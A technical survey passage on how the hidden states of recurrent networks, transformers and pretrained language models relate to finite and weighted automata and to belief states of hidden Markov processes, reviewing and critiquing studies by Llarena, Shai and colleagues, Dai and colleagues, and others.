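When an automaton for a task is known, an analyst can skip extraction and look for the automaton's states among a network's hidden states. Llarena did this for parity, OR and AND, using the linear form as the reference for what a hidden state should look like. He announced the study as an unpublished manuscript on 25 December 2024 and limited it to regular languages, the languages that finite automata can recognize.

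### Points, lines and regions

Llarena trained every model on all 8,191 binary strings of up to 12 symbols. He validated them on 100 strings of 13 to 18 symbols and tested them on 100 strings of 19 to 24 symbols. The study covers only the models that made no errors on any of these sets, counting an output as correct if it came within 1% of its target.

He compared weighted automata with simple (Elman) recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. He also studied feedforward networks, convolutional networks and transformers, none of which keep a running memory. All the trained models had one layer and at most three hidden dimensions.

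| Model | Dimensions for parity | For OR | For AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Simple recurrent network | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GRU | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| LSTM | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Feedforward network | built by hand | 2 | 2 |
| Convolutional network | none | 2 | 1 |
| Transformer | built by hand | 2 | 2 |

For each trained model, Llarena plotted the hidden state after every prefix of 0101 and joined consecutive points with labelled arrows. The plotting routine merges points within a set distance of each other. He then compared the drawing with the automaton's state diagram.

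In the weighted automata, each state of the deterministic automaton appeared as a single point. The recurrent networks often had more points than the automaton has states. If their output was linear, the points for one automaton state lay on a line. If the output passed through a softmax, they lay anywhere in a decision region, the part of the hidden space where the network gives one answer. Llarena suggested that more non-linear operations produce more points and confine them less, and that training does not favor merging points that the output layer already treats alike.

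### Reading two learned automata

Gradient descent produced this weighted automaton for parity:

- α = (0.670, −0.376) and β = (0.640, 1.142)
- A(0) is the identity
- A(1), as printed, has rows (1.011, 0.061) and (−0.355, −1.011).

With column vectors, the printed A(1) gives the string 1 a value of 0.58 instead of 1, so it must be transposed. The transposed matrix has rows (1.011, −0.355) and (0.061, −1.011), and the calculation becomes:

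- nothing read: (0.670, −0.376), value 0.00
- after 1: (0.811, 0.421), value 1.00
- after 11: (0.670, −0.376), value 0.00

Llarena observed that this matrix, like the textbook swap matrix, squares to the identity, so applying it twice restores the original state. The change of basis is the matrix B with rows (0.811, 0.670) and (0.421, −0.376), which maps the textbook vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its columns, the learned state vectors for "odd" and "even". A(1) exchanges these columns, so A(1)B equals B times the swap matrix, and Bᵀβ gives the textbook final vector (1, 0). The learned automaton is therefore the textbook one in other coordinates, up to rounding.

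The learned OR automaton has α = (0.910, 0.866) and β = (0.841, −0.884). After the same transposition, A(1) has rows (1.018, 0.142) and (−0.128, −0.018). The first 1 moves the state vector to (1.049, −0.132), which gives a value of 1, and later 1s leave the vector unchanged. Llarena identified A(1) as a projection, a matrix that equals its own square, as the textbook OR matrix does.

The entries of A(1) depend on the basis, so the facts to interpret are the equations A(1)² = I for parity and A(1)² = A(1) for OR, which hold in any basis. Any automaton that computes the right function with the minimal number of dimensions satisfies its equation, so checking these equations confirms that training succeeded but could not have revealed a different mechanism.

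### What accuracy already guarantees

Much of the pattern of points, lines and regions would appear in any network that makes no errors. Every prefix of a binary string is itself a binary string with a correct answer, and a recurrent network's hidden state after 010 is the same whether the string ends there or continues. In an error-free network, each hidden state must therefore lie in the decision region for its prefix's correct answer.

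The automata for parity, OR and AND have one state for each answer. The parity automaton, for example, is in "odd" exactly when the answer is 1. A network's decision region for an answer is therefore also a region for an automaton state. The transitions must match too, since a correct network moves between regions as the correct answers change. Llarena describes the hidden states as homomorphic to the automaton, meaning that one can map them onto its states in a way that respects the transitions. Every error-free recurrent network for parity, OR or AND has such a map.

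The lines also follow from accuracy. A linear output gives one equation that the hidden state must satisfy, leaving a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Two independent outputs, one for each class, leave a line in three dimensions. If every output is within 1% of its target, hidden states with the same answer lie close to the same line or plane.

Single points require minimality as well. Suppose that the prefixes p and q lead to the same automaton state, so that every suffix s gives both the same value. Then

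βᵀA(s)(v(p) − v(q)) = 0 for every s.

In a minimal weighted automaton, the vectors A(s)ᵀβ span the whole space, so v(p) and v(q) must be equal. A non-minimal automaton can have more distinct state vectors. For example, suppose the parity automaton has a third coordinate that starts at 1, doubles at every symbol and has a final weight of 0. Its outputs stay correct, but its state vector never takes the same value twice.

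Llarena saw the same single points whether he used spectral learning or gradient descent. Both sets of automata had the minimal number of dimensions, which is enough to explain the points, although Llarena attributed them to the architecture. The automaton with the doubling coordinate also shows that extra points do not require a non-linear operation.

Llarena acknowledges in a footnote that he treats hidden states as equivalent if they give the same output now, whereas automata theory requires the same output after every continuation. He planned to apply the stricter test in later work.

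### Running sums in networks without a memory

A feedforward network carries no hidden state from one symbol to the next. Llarena's version turns each symbol into a vector, sets negative entries to zero, adds the vectors for all positions and computes the answer from the total. He obtained a sequence of states by putting a dummy symbol at the start and recording the running sum after each symbol.

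The running sum reflected the number of 1s so far for OR and the number of 0s for AND. For OR, the output layer separated zero from all higher counts. Llarena concluded that these networks count first and that the automaton appears only at the output, which divides the counts into two regions.

The running sum after t symbols equals the total the network computes when it receives only those t symbols. An error-free network must therefore classify each running sum correctly, just as a recurrent network must classify each hidden state.

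Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position. Llarena's filters covered two neighbouring symbols, and the network kept each filter's highest response across the string. He replaced this maximum with a running maximum, which reflected the counts only loosely. The running maximum stops changing once every possible pair of neighbouring symbols has occurred, so it cannot keep counting.

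Llarena could not train either network on parity, and he knew of no proof that it was impossible. A short proof exists for his one-layer designs. In the feedforward network, the difference between the two class scores after n 1s has the form s + cn. Parity requires this difference to be positive for n = 1 and n = 3 and negative for n = 2, which is impossible because the value at 2 is the average of the other two. The convolutional network gives 11 and 111 the same answer because both contain the same neighbouring pairs.

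Llarena successfully trained a feedforward network on parity by replacing the sum over positions with a product. The same replacement worked in a transformer, where the product alone was enough, since removing the attention and feedforward layers did not hurt performance.

For his main comparison, he used a feedforward network for parity that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986. It needs one hidden unit for each position in the string. Unit i is on if the string contains at least i 1s, and the output adds the units with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1 and so on. If there are k 1s, the first k units are on, and the sum is 1 for odd k and 0 for even k. For the prefixes 1, 10 and 101, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The network's designers built in the counting, so it is not evidence about what training finds.

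### The transformer's running sum depends on the future

In a transformer, attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from all positions. Llarena's transformers compute their answer from the dummy symbol at the start, so he split the weighted average at that position into a running sum.

In the transformer trained on OR, the start symbol attends only to the 1s, if there are any. In 0101, each 1 receives a weight of 0.5, and the accumulated weight over the five positions is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Llarena interprets this as a count of the 1s read so far, which is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2.

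The transformer's attention weights sum to one over the whole string, so they depend on later symbols. After the prefix 01, the accumulated weight is 1 if the full string is 0100, 0.5 if it is 0101 and 0.33 if it is 0111. A recurrent network has the same hidden state in all three cases. The transformer's running sum is therefore not a state in the automaton's sense, and the model can be accurate on prefixes without this sum matching an automaton state.

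The trained network probably does not count. Llarena lists two dimensions for it. Before attention, the network normalises each vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. In two dimensions, this turns every vector (a, b) into (1, −1) if a is larger and (−1, 1) if b is larger. A trained scaling and shift follow, but only two vectors remain possible. The published attention weights are consistent with this, since the 1s share one weight and the 0s and the start symbol share another. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are, so attention gives the start symbol one vector if the string contains a 1 and another if it does not. This is enough to answer the question without a count, which appears only when the average is split into steps.

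The running sums alone did not reproduce the automaton at the transformer's output. The transformer adds the output of attention to the original vectors, and Llarena found that the two had different scales. By trial and error, he multiplied the original vectors by 100 and the attention output by −0.1, after which the automaton's diagram appeared. This shrinks the contribution of attention a thousandfold relative to the original vectors and reverses its sign, so the diagram belongs to a different network from the trained one. Because the last normalisation allows only two outputs, the rescaling could only affect which prefixes led to each.

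Llarena also trained transformers without the connection that adds the original vectors, and these needed no rescaling. Normalisation may explain this, because a partial sum of identical vectors points in the same direction as the full sum, so both normalise to the same point.

Llarena, citing work by Hahn and Rofin, states that transformers cannot reliably learn parity, so he analysed a transformer that Chiang and Cholak constructed in 2022, with two layers and no normalisation. The running sum in its first layer gives the number of 1s, and its output alternates between the two states without rescaling. The outputs for "odd" and "even" move closer together as the string gets longer, which Llarena offset by multiplying the final scores by a large constant, such as a million.

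Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, instead ran the transformer separately on every prefix and used the final vector at the prefix's start symbol as the state, so symbols after the prefix cannot affect it. They describe the resulting transitions as a "simulation" because the transformer processes a whole string at once and does not compute each of these vectors from the previous one. If the classifier makes no errors, each vector must again lie in the correct decision region.

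### Decoding larger automata

A more demanding comparison needs automata in which several states give the same answer. For instance, the automaton that accepts strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three has two rejecting states. An accurate network must somehow distinguish them, because reading another 1 leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other, but its current output is the same for both.

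In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared hidden states with automaton states on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose smallest deterministic automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They ran the network and the automaton on the same strings, then trained a decoder to predict the automaton's state from the network's hidden state after each symbol.

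Non-linear decoders (a support vector machine with a curved boundary and small neural networks) were no more accurate than linear ones (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine). Neither type was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata got larger.

The decoders often confused particular states, so Michalenko and colleagues merged automaton states into groups, which they call superstates. At each step, their algorithm merged the two groups whose combination most increased decoding accuracy. To measure transition accuracy, they decoded the hidden state before a symbol and followed the automaton's transition for that symbol from the decoded state. They then checked whether the hidden state after the symbol decoded to the group containing the new automaton state.

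The linear decoder usually needed only a few merges to reach 90% accuracy. Merging always makes decoding easier, and accuracy is 100% when only one group is left, so they compared the result with random merges, which needed more steps. Random merging is a weak baseline, because an algorithm that selects merges for their accuracy should beat it on almost any set of vectors, including the hidden states of an untrained network.

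The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simple email addresses, the first merges joined two states at different places in the address, both of which can be followed by more letters from a to d. In a language of dates, the algorithm tended to merge states that occur at the same position in the string.

Unlike Llarena's regions, these groups are not implied by the network's accuracy. For any two states of a minimal deterministic automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a network that had fully merged them would make a mistake on that continuation. If the network's hidden state did not distinguish the parts of an email address, for example, the network should accept some malformed addresses. The groups therefore predict particular errors, which one could test for by giving the network strings that should trigger them.

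The training data may have encouraged the merging. Michalenko and colleagues made the rejected strings by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted ones, so every rejected string contained the same characters as an accepted string. Training therefore did not require the network to separate two automaton states that differ only on strings with other combinations of characters. Poor decoders could also make states look merged. To test this, Michalenko and colleagues trained an oversized non-linear decoder, which never reached zero error even on its own training data. This suggests that the hidden states for different automaton states did overlap.

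### Agreement on all continuations

The stricter definition of equivalence compares two prefixes by their outputs after every possible suffix, which means comparing their rows in the Hankel matrix. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test for networks that predict the next token in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. A network makes a compression error when it allows different continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same automaton state. It makes a distinction error when two prefixes lead to different states and it misses the continuations that tell them apart.

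This test is useful for models that are almost right, or whose accuracy an analyst has checked only on a sample, such as 100 strings. It adds nothing for a model that is right about every string. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton, meaning that it allows exactly the right continuations, if and only if it always allows exactly the right next tokens.

One of their examples is a version of Connect-4 in which two players play until they fill a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. A model that ignores the board and chooses columns at random still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Testing continuations long enough to fill a column reveals that the model doesn't track which columns are full.

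The gap also appeared in transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. The models proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. Their internal vectors seemed to encode the current location, but their implicit maps were inconsistent under the compression and distinction tests, so decoding a state from a network does not show that the network treats it consistently. A map reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations, and the models often failed when a detour forced them off the route.

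In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units to compute parity on all strings of up to 10 symbols. They examined its hidden vectors and counted two prefixes as the same state only if they had the same vector. At first, the network developed a separate state for each training string, and these states formed a tree. Once it had fitted the training data, states began to merge. When only finitely many remained, the error fell suddenly at all lengths, and the network still worked on strings of 10,000 symbols.

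Accuracy on the training strings did not force these mergers, since the tree fitted the same strings perfectly. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this with a simplified model of two nearby hidden vectors. If moving one vector towards the other improves its predictions, gradient descent pulls them together. The squared distance between them at the end of training is

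d² = a/2 + √(a²/4 + b²).

Here b is zero only if the two prefixes have the same correct answers after every continuation in the training data. The number a is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of these continuations. If b is zero and a is negative, d is zero and the states merge. The states never merge if b is nonzero.

The model also predicts that prefixes merge only if they are long enough. In the experiment, short prefixes kept separate hidden vectors, and the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm still reduced it to the usual parity machine. This may help explain the extra points in Llarena's drawings, which show only prefixes of up to four symbols. His networks were much smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive.

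### Changing the state and watching the output

Llarena calls explanations based on automata causal because they break a computation into steps. A direct test of causation is to change the proposed state inside the network and check whether the output changes as the automaton predicts. In a recurrent network, this test is informative when it replaces only the part of the hidden state thought to store one variable. Replacing the whole hidden state proves little because that state determines everything that follows.

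Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran such tests on a counting task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. A network reads 1 to 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and must produce one response symbol per item before stopping. One program for this task counts up during the first phase and down during the second, and stops at zero. Grant and colleagues trained a rotation of the hidden space that isolates a few directions for the count. They then copied the values along these directions from one run into another and checked whether the network produced the number of symbols that the program predicts.

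In one LSTM with 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but copying just these two gave the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials. A strong correlation with an automaton's variable was therefore not enough to identify where the network stores it. Rotations did much better on GRUs and LSTMs when the items and responses were different symbols, which supports the up-and-down program for those networks.

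When items and responses shared one symbol, rotations failed on the GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. The up-and-down program passed in more than 95% of trials, but so did a program that keeps separate counts of items and responses. A possible explanation comes from the theory of minimal automata. If d is the number of items and r the number of responses, an invertible linear map turns (d, r) into (d − r, r), so the two programs store the same information in different coordinates. A test that allows every change of basis cannot easily distinguish them. It can still rule out some programs. A third program reached only 72.2% when items and responses had different symbols and 89.4% when they shared one.

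In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. The transformers still recomputed the count from the original tokens at each step. If that vector had carried a running count, they should have continued with the other sequence's count. Grant and colleagues also proved that transformers with too few layers must recompute the count in this way. Information moves between positions only through attention, so passing a count along one symbol at a time would need another layer for each step.

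## Hidden states as beliefs about a hidden process

For parity, a prefix fully determines the automaton's state, but in language modeling the words so far may not determine the state of the source producing the text. The best a network can then do is keep a probability for each possible state. A weighted automaton's state vector can hold such probabilities, and since 2024 researchers have looked for them inside transformers.

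### Processes that emit tokens

A hidden Markov model is a machine with finitely many states that emits tokens at random. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Let row i and column j of A(x) hold the probability that the machine, when in state j, emits x and moves to state i. Let α hold the starting probabilities, and let β contain only ones. Then

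βᵀ A(xₙ) … A(x₁) α

is the probability that the first n tokens are x₁…xₙ, since the weight of each path is the probability of taking it and emitting those tokens. A hidden Markov model is therefore a weighted automaton. Its values are the probabilities of beginnings rather than of complete strings, so the values of all strings of any one length sum to one.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) defines a generalized hidden Markov model as a weighted automaton that meets three conditions: βᵀA = βᵀ, where A is the sum of the matrices of all tokens; βᵀα = 1; and every string has a non-negative value. The first two conditions make the values of all strings of length n sum to 1, because βᵀAⁿα = βᵀα = 1. With the third condition, these values form a probability distribution, even though some matrix entries can be negative.

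### The predictive vector

After a prefix w, the state vector is A(w)α, and its total, βᵀA(w)α, is the probability of w. The probability that the string s comes next is the probability of ws divided by that of w:

P(s after w) = βᵀA(s)A(w)α / βᵀA(w)α = βᵀA(s) η(w), where η(w) = A(w)α / βᵀA(w)α.

The predictive vector η(w) is the state vector rescaled to total one, and it determines the probability of every continuation. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, its entries are the probabilities of the hidden states given the prefix, so researchers also call it a belief state. When the token x arrives, the new vector is

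η(wx) = A(x)η(w) / βᵀA(x)η(w).

The denominator is the probability of x after w.

A two-state model from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, makes a small example. In state 1 the machine always emits a 1, then stays or moves to state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it is equally likely to emit a 1 and stay or to emit a 0 and return to state 1. A(1) has rows (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and A(0) has rows (0, 1/2) and (0, 0). If both states are equally likely at the start, reading a 1 gives:

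- multiply by the token's matrix: A(1)(1/2, 1/2) = (1/4, 1/2)
- add the entries: 3/4, the probability of a 1
- divide by the total: (1/3, 2/3)

A second 1 gives (1/4, 3/4) and a third gives (1/5, 4/5), so state 2 becomes more likely as the run of 1s grows. The machine emits a 0 only when it moves from state 2 to state 1, so the vector after a 0 is (1, 0). The model has infinitely many predictive vectors, despite having only two hidden states, because each additional 1 in a run produces a new vector.

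The division is the only non-linear step, and one can postpone it. Multiplying twice by A(1) gives (1/8, 3/8), and dividing by the total of 1/2 gives (1/4, 3/4) as before. However, the undivided vector shrinks with every token whose predicted probability is below 1, so rescaling helps a network with limited precision.

Rescaling makes the vector's update nonlinear. After n 1s the first coordinate is 1/(n + 2), so the table for prefixes of i 1s and suffixes of j 1s has entries 1/(i + j + 2). This is another Cauchy matrix, and its rank is infinite, so no finite weighted automaton outputs this coordinate. A two-dimensional automaton can still compute the unscaled vector, and a single division then gives the coordinate.

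### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) were the first to look for predictive vectors in transformers. Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each state has its own token, which the process emits more often than the other two when it enters that state. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty that the process is in one state. Each token's update maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it, and applying the three updates repeatedly, in every order, produces a fractal.

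They trained a transformer to predict the next token and recorded its residual stream, the 64-dimensional vector at each position that every layer adds to. They then used linear regression to fit a map b ≈ Wa + c from the last layer's activations a to the correct beliefs b. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. The choice of basis for the predictive vectors does not affect this test, because the fitted map can absorb any change of basis.

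The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map from 64 dimensions could not produce the fractal from unrelated activations.

Still, Mess3 is a lenient test, because good prediction alone explains much of the match between beliefs and activations. With the settings used in later studies, the machine stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6. If b is the current belief in a state, the probability that its token comes next is 0.26 + 0.22b. The whole belief can therefore be computed from the next-token probabilities, which all lie between 0.26 and 0.48, where the logarithm is nearly linear. A network that predicts well must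 produce logits close to the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a shared constant. The beliefs are then almost a linear function of the logits, which are themselves a linear function of the last layer's normalised activations.

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree), and repeats. An observer who knows where a triple starts gives even odds for the second bit whatever the first bit was, but must remember the first bit to predict the third. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, but they could from all layers joined into one long vector. The distances between the recovered points followed the distances between the correct beliefs much better than those between next-token predictions. R², the share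 of variation that a fit explains, was 0.95 for the beliefs and 0.31 for the predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token.

### Why the information is necessary and the linear format is not

Although a recurrent network is trained only to predict the next token, its loss also depends on distinctions between prefixes that matter later. If two prefixes have different predictive vectors in a minimal model, their correct next-token predictions differ after some continuation, just as some continuation distinguishes any two states of a minimal automaton. A network that gives both prefixes the same hidden state will get at least one of those predictions wrong.

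The argument is weaker for transformers because attention can access earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the necessary information is present across the layers at each position. The result for the XOR process fits this hypothesis.

Neither argument requires a linear format. In the two-state model above, a network could store just the number k of 1s since the last 0. This number determines the belief, (1/(k + 1), k/(k + 1)), and hence all predictions, but the belief is not a linear function of it. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a real transformer by hand so that it solved the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite this network and conclude that the linear format is an empirical finding about what gradient descent produces. They did not test whether the trained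 networks use the vectors to carry out the update.

### How attention replaces a step-by-step update

The exact belief update processes tokens in order, whereas attention handles all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how this difference affects a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. After the attention step, the activations formed a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs. The correct fractal appeared only after the feedforward layer, which processes each position separately.

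They derived the first fractal by assuming that attention can only add up separate contributions from the tokens. The calculation starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π. For each earlier token, it adds the change that this token alone would make to the probabilities of the current states:

r = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token at position s) − π].

In Mess3 a token's effect shrinks by the same factor at every step. If x is the probability of moving to a particular other state, the factor is 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the summed matrix A. For x = 0.15, it is 0.55, so a token three steps back has about a sixth of its original effect. The trained network's attention weights decayed in this way and depended very little on the tokens themselves. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the three corners of the triangle, one for each token.

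This sum follows a simple recurrence that multiplies r − π by A at each step and adds a vector for the new token. The recurrence is an Elman network without its non-linear function, and it uses the same matrix for every token. The resulting error is easy to see in a long run of one token. After the first token, the sum and the exact update both give that token's state a probability of 0.6, but as the run continues, the sum approaches 0.93 and the exact belief only 0.82. The feedforward layer has to correct such differences. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its effect as a smooth warping of the triangle but give no formula for it.

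Their account also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, and a token's effect changes sign with every step. One head cannot reproduce this because attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with one head did perform worse on such processes. When the transformer had two heads, one handled even distances and the other handled odd distances, and they added vectors in opposite directions. The sum matched the observed activations best when a state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

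### Processes that need negative numbers

The Bloch Walk is a process with four tokens that no finite hidden Markov model can generate, but a three-dimensional generalized hidden Markov model can. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used in 2026, the first token's matrix, A(0), has rows (0.25, 0, 0.15), (0, −0.2, 0) and (0.15, 0, 0.25). The predictive vector has the form (1, u, v) and starts at (1, 0, 0), and β = (1, 0, 0). The probabilities of the four tokens are 0.25 + 0.15v, 0.25 − 0.15v, 0.25 + 0.15u and 0.25 − 0.15u. If the first token comes up, multiplying the starting vector by A(0) gives (0.25, 0, 0.15), and dividing by the token's probability, 0.25, gives (1, 0, 0.6). The probability of the same token is then 0.34, and if it comes up again, v rises to about 0.88.

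This is consistent with the theorem that negative weights add little to what finite machines can compute. The theorem allows rescaling a probabilistic automaton's values and adding a constant, but a hidden Markov model has to produce the probabilities directly.

The Bloch Walk takes its name from physics. Repeatedly measuring a single quantum bit can generate the process, and u and v are coordinates in a disc that describes the bit's state. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the Bloch Walk and on the Moon process, which has a finite generalized model but no finite quantum one. In each case, a linear map with a constant term recovered the predictive vectors from the activations. The error was higher for untrained networks and when the target was an ordinary hidden Markov model based on the last three tokens.

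They present this as evidence that networks go beyond classical models of computation, but the networks are ordinary programs and only have to store two real numbers for the Bloch Walk. The result does show that searching only for probabilities of hidden states would be too narrow, and that the weighted automaton, with its arbitrary real weights, is the better template. As with Mess3, the next-token probabilities of the Bloch Walk determine the whole predictive vector, so accurate prediction again accounts for part of the match.

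### Several hidden processes at once

A realistic source has many parts that change at the same time, and its number of joint states is the product of the number of states in each part. Suppose two copies of the two-state model run side by side, with beliefs a = (1/3, 2/3) and b = (1/4, 3/4). The joint belief is the tensor product a ⊗ b = (1/12, 3/12, 2/12, 6/12), which multiplies each entry of a by each entry of b. A network could store the joint belief or just the two separate ones.

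Separate storage loses nothing if the matrix of every token is itself a tensor product, A(x) = A₁(x) ⊗ A₂(x), and the starting vector is one too. Tensor products satisfy

(A₁ ⊗ A₂)(a ⊗ b) = (A₁a) ⊗ (A₂b),

and the total of the result is the product of the two totals. Each factor can therefore do its own multiplication and division, and the joint vector remains a tensor product after every token. Shai and colleagues call such factors conditionally independent, because the observed token is all that links their updates.

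The experiment combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, each of these five factors emitted a hidden sub-token, and each combination of sub-tokens had its own token. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, or 433 with the beginning-of-sequence marker. The network received only the token numbers, which didn't show that each token stood for five separate outcomes. Each factor is described by a vector with three entries. A joint vector for all five factors has 3⁵ = 243 entries, and because their total is fixed, it varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate vectors vary in two dimensions each, or 10 in all.

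A linear map recovered all five factors from the activations of a four-layer transformer. Both formats allow this, because each separate belief is also a linear function of the joint one. The number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variance in the activations distinguished the two formats. The prediction was 10 for separate storage and 135 for joint storage, since the joint vectors vary very little in many of their 242 dimensions. The network needed about 100 before training and 11 after. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold the full joint vector, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

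Shai and colleagues then varied one factor at a time to find the directions that represented it. The two main directions for each factor became nearly perpendicular to those for the others. This separation began in the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before its first layer. These vectors occupied about 12 dimensions, which matches two for each three-way sub-token and three for each four-way one.

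They made the factors dependent in two ways. In one experiment, the factors formed a chain, and each factor's matrix depended on sub-tokens from earlier in the chain. This correlated the factors, but each token still determined all of its sub-tokens, so the token's matrix was still a tensor product. The network again settled at 10 dimensions.

In the other experiment, a random token replaced the correct one with probability ε. A genuine token carries information about all five factors and a random one carries none, but an observer can't tell which kind it is, so the beliefs about different factors become correlated. The token's matrix is now a sum of tensor products, which is generally not itself a tensor product, so storing beliefs about each factor separately loses information. For every ε up to 0.5, the networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within the first few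 hundred training steps. At high noise, the representations later expanded and the networks' predictions improved. At low noise, the representations stayed close to the format that stores each factor separately.

Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference of transformers for separate factors. Part of the preference may come from the output layer. If the factors are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum of five terms, one for each factor. The softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, so the last layer does not have to represent the products. The same holds for the chain. Recurrent networks, which end in the same kind of output layer, showed a similar but weaker tendency. A simple recurrent network with 32 units used about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units used about 16.

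*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the test to text closer to ordinary language. A hidden process with eight states steered a teacher model as it wrote, and a student model was trained on the resulting text. A linear map recovered a noisy version of the correct beliefs from the student's residual stream. The R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The paper attributes this difference to the student's knowledge of how one state limits the next. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the current state in the text, which does not require knowing the hidden process's transition probabilities.

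### Pretrained language models

The networks in the experiments so far were trained on the process they were tested on. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave strings from unfamiliar hidden Markov models to 12 existing language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without further training, the models had to infer both the process and its current state from the string. The 75 processes had four hidden states and two, four or eight tokens, and differed in how random their transitions and emissions were. As the strings grew to 4,096 tokens, most models' predictions approached those of an ideal observer who knows the process. The OLMo models did worst, and their predictions became less accurate on long strings.

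Dai and colleagues compared these predictions with those of several known algorithms:

- Baum–Welch repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of a hidden Markov model to fit the string.
- The spectral method estimates a weighted automaton from the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples, and updates its state vector token by token.
- A linear n-gram predictor gives each of the last n tokens a separate, additive influence on the next.
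- A non-linear n-gram predictor has a separate prediction for every combination of the last n tokens.

No algorithm matched the language models on all processes. Dai and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicted well even from very short strings, while the language models improved gradually. They proved that transformers can implement the other three algorithms, so they could not tell from the predictions alone which one the models use.

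They therefore looked inside Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. For each layer, they reduced the residual stream to its main directions of variation, usually eight, and fitted a linear probe (a linear map from activations to a quantity of interest) to each algorithm's internal quantities. To test whether the model used what the probe had found, they took two strings that called for different beliefs, ran the model on one of them, and changed its activations at one layer and position. They replaced the entire vector with the one from the other string, replaced only its components along the eight main directions, or made the smallest change that made the probe output the other string's value. They then counted how often the model's top prediction switched to the one that the other string's value implied.

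Two kinds of process gave contrasting results. In the "slow" process, states last a long time and tokens are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many tokens. In the "fast" process, the latest token is almost enough to identify the state.

| Information | Can a probe decode it? | Does changing it redirect the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, slow process, first three layers | yes | no, even when replacing the entire vector |
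| Correct belief, slow process, late layers | yes | yes |
| Prediction from the last token alone, slow process | yes | almost never |
| Prediction from the last token alone, fast process | yes | nearly as often as the correct belief |
| Correct belief, OLMo-2-1B, both processes | yes | no, even when replacing the entire vector |

Activations can thus contain information at a location without that location affecting the output. Replacing one vector in the first layers may have failed because a transformer's later layers can still collect the original information from earlier positions, which were left unchanged. Other tests by Dai and colleagues fit this explanation. When they left the current position alone and replaced only the one before it, the prediction hardly changed, but when tokens were noisy, replacing the previous four to six positions was often enough to change it.

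Changing the n-gram predictor's quantity affected the output more than changing any other algorithm's. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate a finite-window predictor and do not carry out the optimal step-by-step update. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the result suggests. The quantity they changed for the n-gram predictor is its next-token prediction, and the residual stream in late layers already resembles the model's output, so changing that quantity there comes close to editing the answer. On the slow process, the model's predictions also agreed with the linear n-gram predictor's from about 64 tokens onwards, but still differed from the spectral method's at 4,096. The intervention results may therefore partly repeat the finding that the outputs are similar.

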